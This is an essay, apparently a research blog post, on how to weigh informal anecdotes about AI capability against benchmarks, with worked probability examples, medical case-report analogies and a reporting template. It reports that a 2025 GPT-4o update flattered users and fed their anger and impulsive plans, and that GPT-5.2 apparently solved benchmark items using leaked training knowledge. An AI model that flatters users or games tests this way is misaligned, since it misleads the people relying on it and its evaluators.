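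A success report with a good ratio can become weak evidence when many people have tried the model. Suppose 100 nurses try it, and everyone who gets a valid rota posts it. If the model is capable, at least one success is almost certain. If it isn't, and each nurse still has a 2% chance of a valid rota, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. Seeing a success post then has a ratio of only 1.15, even though the rota is valid. With false successes at 0.1%, the ratio would be about 10, so good documentation partly makes up for an unknown number of tries. Comparisons between models also need repeats. Grynets and colleagues found an apparent improvement of 23.3 points in one test, but a loss of 9.3 when they repeated it, and they label any single run "unreplicated".

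The ratios of independent reports multiply. Two separate successes with a ratio of 15 each give 225, but two posts about the same success still give 15. In January 2026 Willison wrote that the models of the previous November felt like "an inflection point" for coding. In May, Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, described the same shift and quoted Willison. Fowler adds evidence, having stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades, but a reader shouldn't treat the two reports as independent. Drug-safety databases also contain duplicates, though *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* puts them at typically below 5% of reports. The share is probably far higher on social media, where people can repost a story with one click.

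A reporter's expertise and interests affect the weight of success and failure reports differently. In the rota example, if a user accepts faulty work, the ratio for their success reports falls from 15 to 2. The ratio for their failure reports stays at 1.4, because leniency makes those reports rarer by the same factor whether or not the model is capable. If a user instead wrongly rejects a fifth of good rotas, the ratio for praise stays at 15 and the ratio for a complaint drops from 1.4 to about 1.3. So praise deserves particular attention when it comes from someone who is hard to please or who would rather the model had failed. Expertise also makes a complaint more credible. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and Anthropic confirmed faults in the product. But "unusable" describes that executive's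 work, and other people's may have suffered much less.

The date of a report can help explain it. On 10 April 2026, Anthropic fixed a bug that made Claude Code forgetful, so the bug could explain a complaint of forgetfulness from 5 April but not one from 5 May. Reports of failure also go out of date faster than reports of success. If a model could do something last year, its successors probably can too, but a failure last year is only weak evidence that this year's model will fail.

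### Possible, typical, reliable or useful

The same report can be weak evidence about one claim and strong evidence about another. If a nurse types one careless sentence and gets an invalid rota, that hardly counts against the claim that the model can produce a valid one, but it counts heavily against the claim that it does so reliably from a one-sentence prompt. Suppose such prompts work either 99% of the time or only half the time. A failure is then 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50 times as likely under the second hypothesis, while a success is only about twice as likely under the first.

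| Report | Possible | Typical | Reliable | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checked success | Strong support | Slight support | Slight support | Little either way |
| One failure, careless try | Slight evidence against | Slight evidence against | Strong evidence against, for that way of working | Little either way |
| One failure, thorough elicitation | Fairly strong evidence against | Strong evidence against | Strong evidence against | Some evidence against |
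| 100 recorded tries, no failures | Settles it | Strong support for similar tasks | Makes a failure rate above 3% unlikely | Little either way |
| Fair comparison with and without the model | Some support | Some support | Little either way | Strong support if the model helped |

Evidence that a model can do a task reliably doesn't show that the work is useful, because people may not want it or may take longer to check it than to do it by hand. A user's impression of the time saved is poor evidence of usefulness. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Users give better evidence when they say what happened to the work afterwards, for example that a hospital ward followed the model's rota for a month with only two corrections.

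### The case for trusting anecdotes more

Anecdotes are usually available sooner than trial results. Willison (2026) described the November models' effect on coding within weeks, whereas METR's second trial of programmers took about six months and was inconclusive.

Informal reports can also reveal faults that formal tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released the update because the automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days later and described the release as "the wrong call".

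Similarly, in 2026 two unrelated internal experiments hid Claude Code's forgetfulness bug from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Anthropic also explained that its tests had missed the faults in 2025 partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user watching the model work may see such mistakes even when a test that scores only the final answer misses them.

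Another argument for giving anecdotes weight is that they describe real work. When Itzhak and colleagues asked people what benchmarks fail to measure, the most common answer was how well a model fits their workflow and style. Informal trials can also improve formal tests. One practitioner in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate AI products, uses early "vibe checks" to decide what to look for in later tests.

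Finally, benchmarks become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability for about a year and a half. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 problems, selected from 1,699 that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers on each. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting results.

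OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem didn't specify.

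About 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left for genuine improvement. The models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included a required detail drawn from information about a later version of the software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". A programmer who said in early 2026 that a higher score made no difference to real work could easily have been right.

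### The case for trusting them less

The GPT-4o episode also supports giving informal reports less weight. The users who tried the update before its release liked it, and OpenAI believes training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make the model flattering. Users' approval was misleading, and even the experts who felt uneasy were more concerned about tone and style than flattery.

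OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how strongly their unease indicates a bad update. If testers object to 90% of bad updates but also to 50% of good ones, they are only 1.8 times as likely to object to a bad update as to a good one. Willison's remark about an inflection point has the same problem. It has held up well, but nobody has counted the posts that wrongly announced a turning point.

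A single complaint is weak evidence because some users complain about every model. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the reports of 2025 or 2026 from normal variation in feedback. An example that someone else can reproduce is much stronger evidence.

The decline of SWE-bench Verified is also a weaker argument for anecdotes than it seems. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark and privately written tasks rather than informal impressions. Popular informal tests presumably become less informative in the same way, since a puzzle that one model fails in a viral post can become training material for later models.

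Anecdotes are better for finding what formal tests have overlooked than for measuring it. A report that a model forgets what it was doing should prompt a test of long sessions to measure how often this happens.

### How medicine uses case reports

Doctors have long published case reports, which describe one patient or a few, for much the same purpose. *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014) lists their main benefits as detecting something new and suggesting hypotheses. In 1961 a letter in the *Lancet* linked the drug thalidomide to severe birth defects, and further reports soon followed. The manufacturer had announced two weeks earlier that it would withdraw the drug, but the letter alerted doctors without the delay of a formal study.

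Case reports can't give rates, because they have no denominator, and they can't establish causes, because they have no comparison group. They are also skewed towards successes. Nissen and Wynn cite a finding that only 5% of the *Lancet*'s case reports described treatments that failed, and another that 99.1% of 435 dental case reports described a success.

A controlled study is supposed to test the suspicion a case report raises, but often nobody runs one. In *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024) cite their earlier check of 63 published reports of suspected drug reactions. Almost six years after publication, 52 had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies had supported only three. For the 2024 paper, they looked at 56 suspected reactions that other researchers had found by searching large collections of reports. Later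 studies had confirmed none of them, and one study had found no link.

Regulators sometimes act before the tests are done. Case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, although the share has dropped to 35% since 2000. Acting early is reasonable when waiting could lead to deaths, and OpenAI did something similar when it acted on a cyber risk that it could not rule out.

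Medicine also grades the strength of a single report. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a scale on which a drug reaction is "possible" if the timing fits but something else could explain it, and "probable" if the timing fits and nothing else explains it. The same terms could apply to a claim that an update made a model worse, which would be only "possible" if the user also installed new tools that week.

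The comparison fails in several ways, mostly to the advantage of AI users:

- **Repeating the test is cheap and usually harmless.** Giving a patient the drug again could show whether it caused the reaction, but it may be dangerous. In *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, a study from Ethiopia, nobody knew in about 80% of cases whether the reaction would return. Anyone can send a prompt another ten times.
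- **One success can settle a claim.** A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered without it. A correct new proof that a model wrote without help leaves no such doubt.
- **Models change much faster than drugs.** A study that takes six years can still help people who take the same drug. A six-year study of a chatbot would mostly describe a product that no longer exists.

AI users can easily repeat a test, so they have less excuse than doctors for reporting a surprising result after one try. But each model is soon replaced, so a quick test of 20 runs is often more useful than a rigorous study published after the next release.

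### A reporting template

*Case reports in medical education* describes a 13-item checklist for medical case reports that a group of researchers published in 2013. Eight items are enough for a post about AI.

In January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google who works on access to its Gemini models, wrote that Claude Code had "generated what we built last year in an hour". The task was to build software that coordinates several AI agents. PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* reports that the post drew 5.4 million views within hours, but it was still one report. Dogan soon added details, which Willison (2026) and The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) quote.

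| What to state | What Dogan's posts state | What they would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A year's result in an hour; later, "a decent toy version" | Which functions of Google's system the toy version has |
| System | Claude Code | The model version and reasoning effort |
| Request and input | Three paragraphs, with no confidential details | The three paragraphs |
| Tries and help | One hour, with further work afterwards | The number of attempts and corrections, with a transcript |
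| Result | Imperfect and not ready for real use, but a useful starting point | The code, and tests that anyone can run |
| Judge | An expert in the problem who works for a competitor | The verdict of a second engineer |
| Comparison | A year of work by a team | The time to build the same toy version by hand |
| Date | 3 January 2026 | Nothing |

Dogan's expertise and employer make the praise more credible, since a Google engineer has little reason to flatter Anthropic. The posts are good evidence that Claude Code could turn a short description into something that impressed an expert.

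Dogan's posts are weak evidence that Claude Code did a year's work in an hour. Google had built several versions during that year without a clear winner, and Dogan explained that coding agents can produce the toy version when the prompt contains the best ideas that survived. Google therefore spent the year finding those ideas as well as writing code, and Claude Code had to do only part of that work. A fairer comparison would time an engineer who already knew the ideas and built the same toy version by hand. If that took a week, Claude Code would have done a week's work in an hour.
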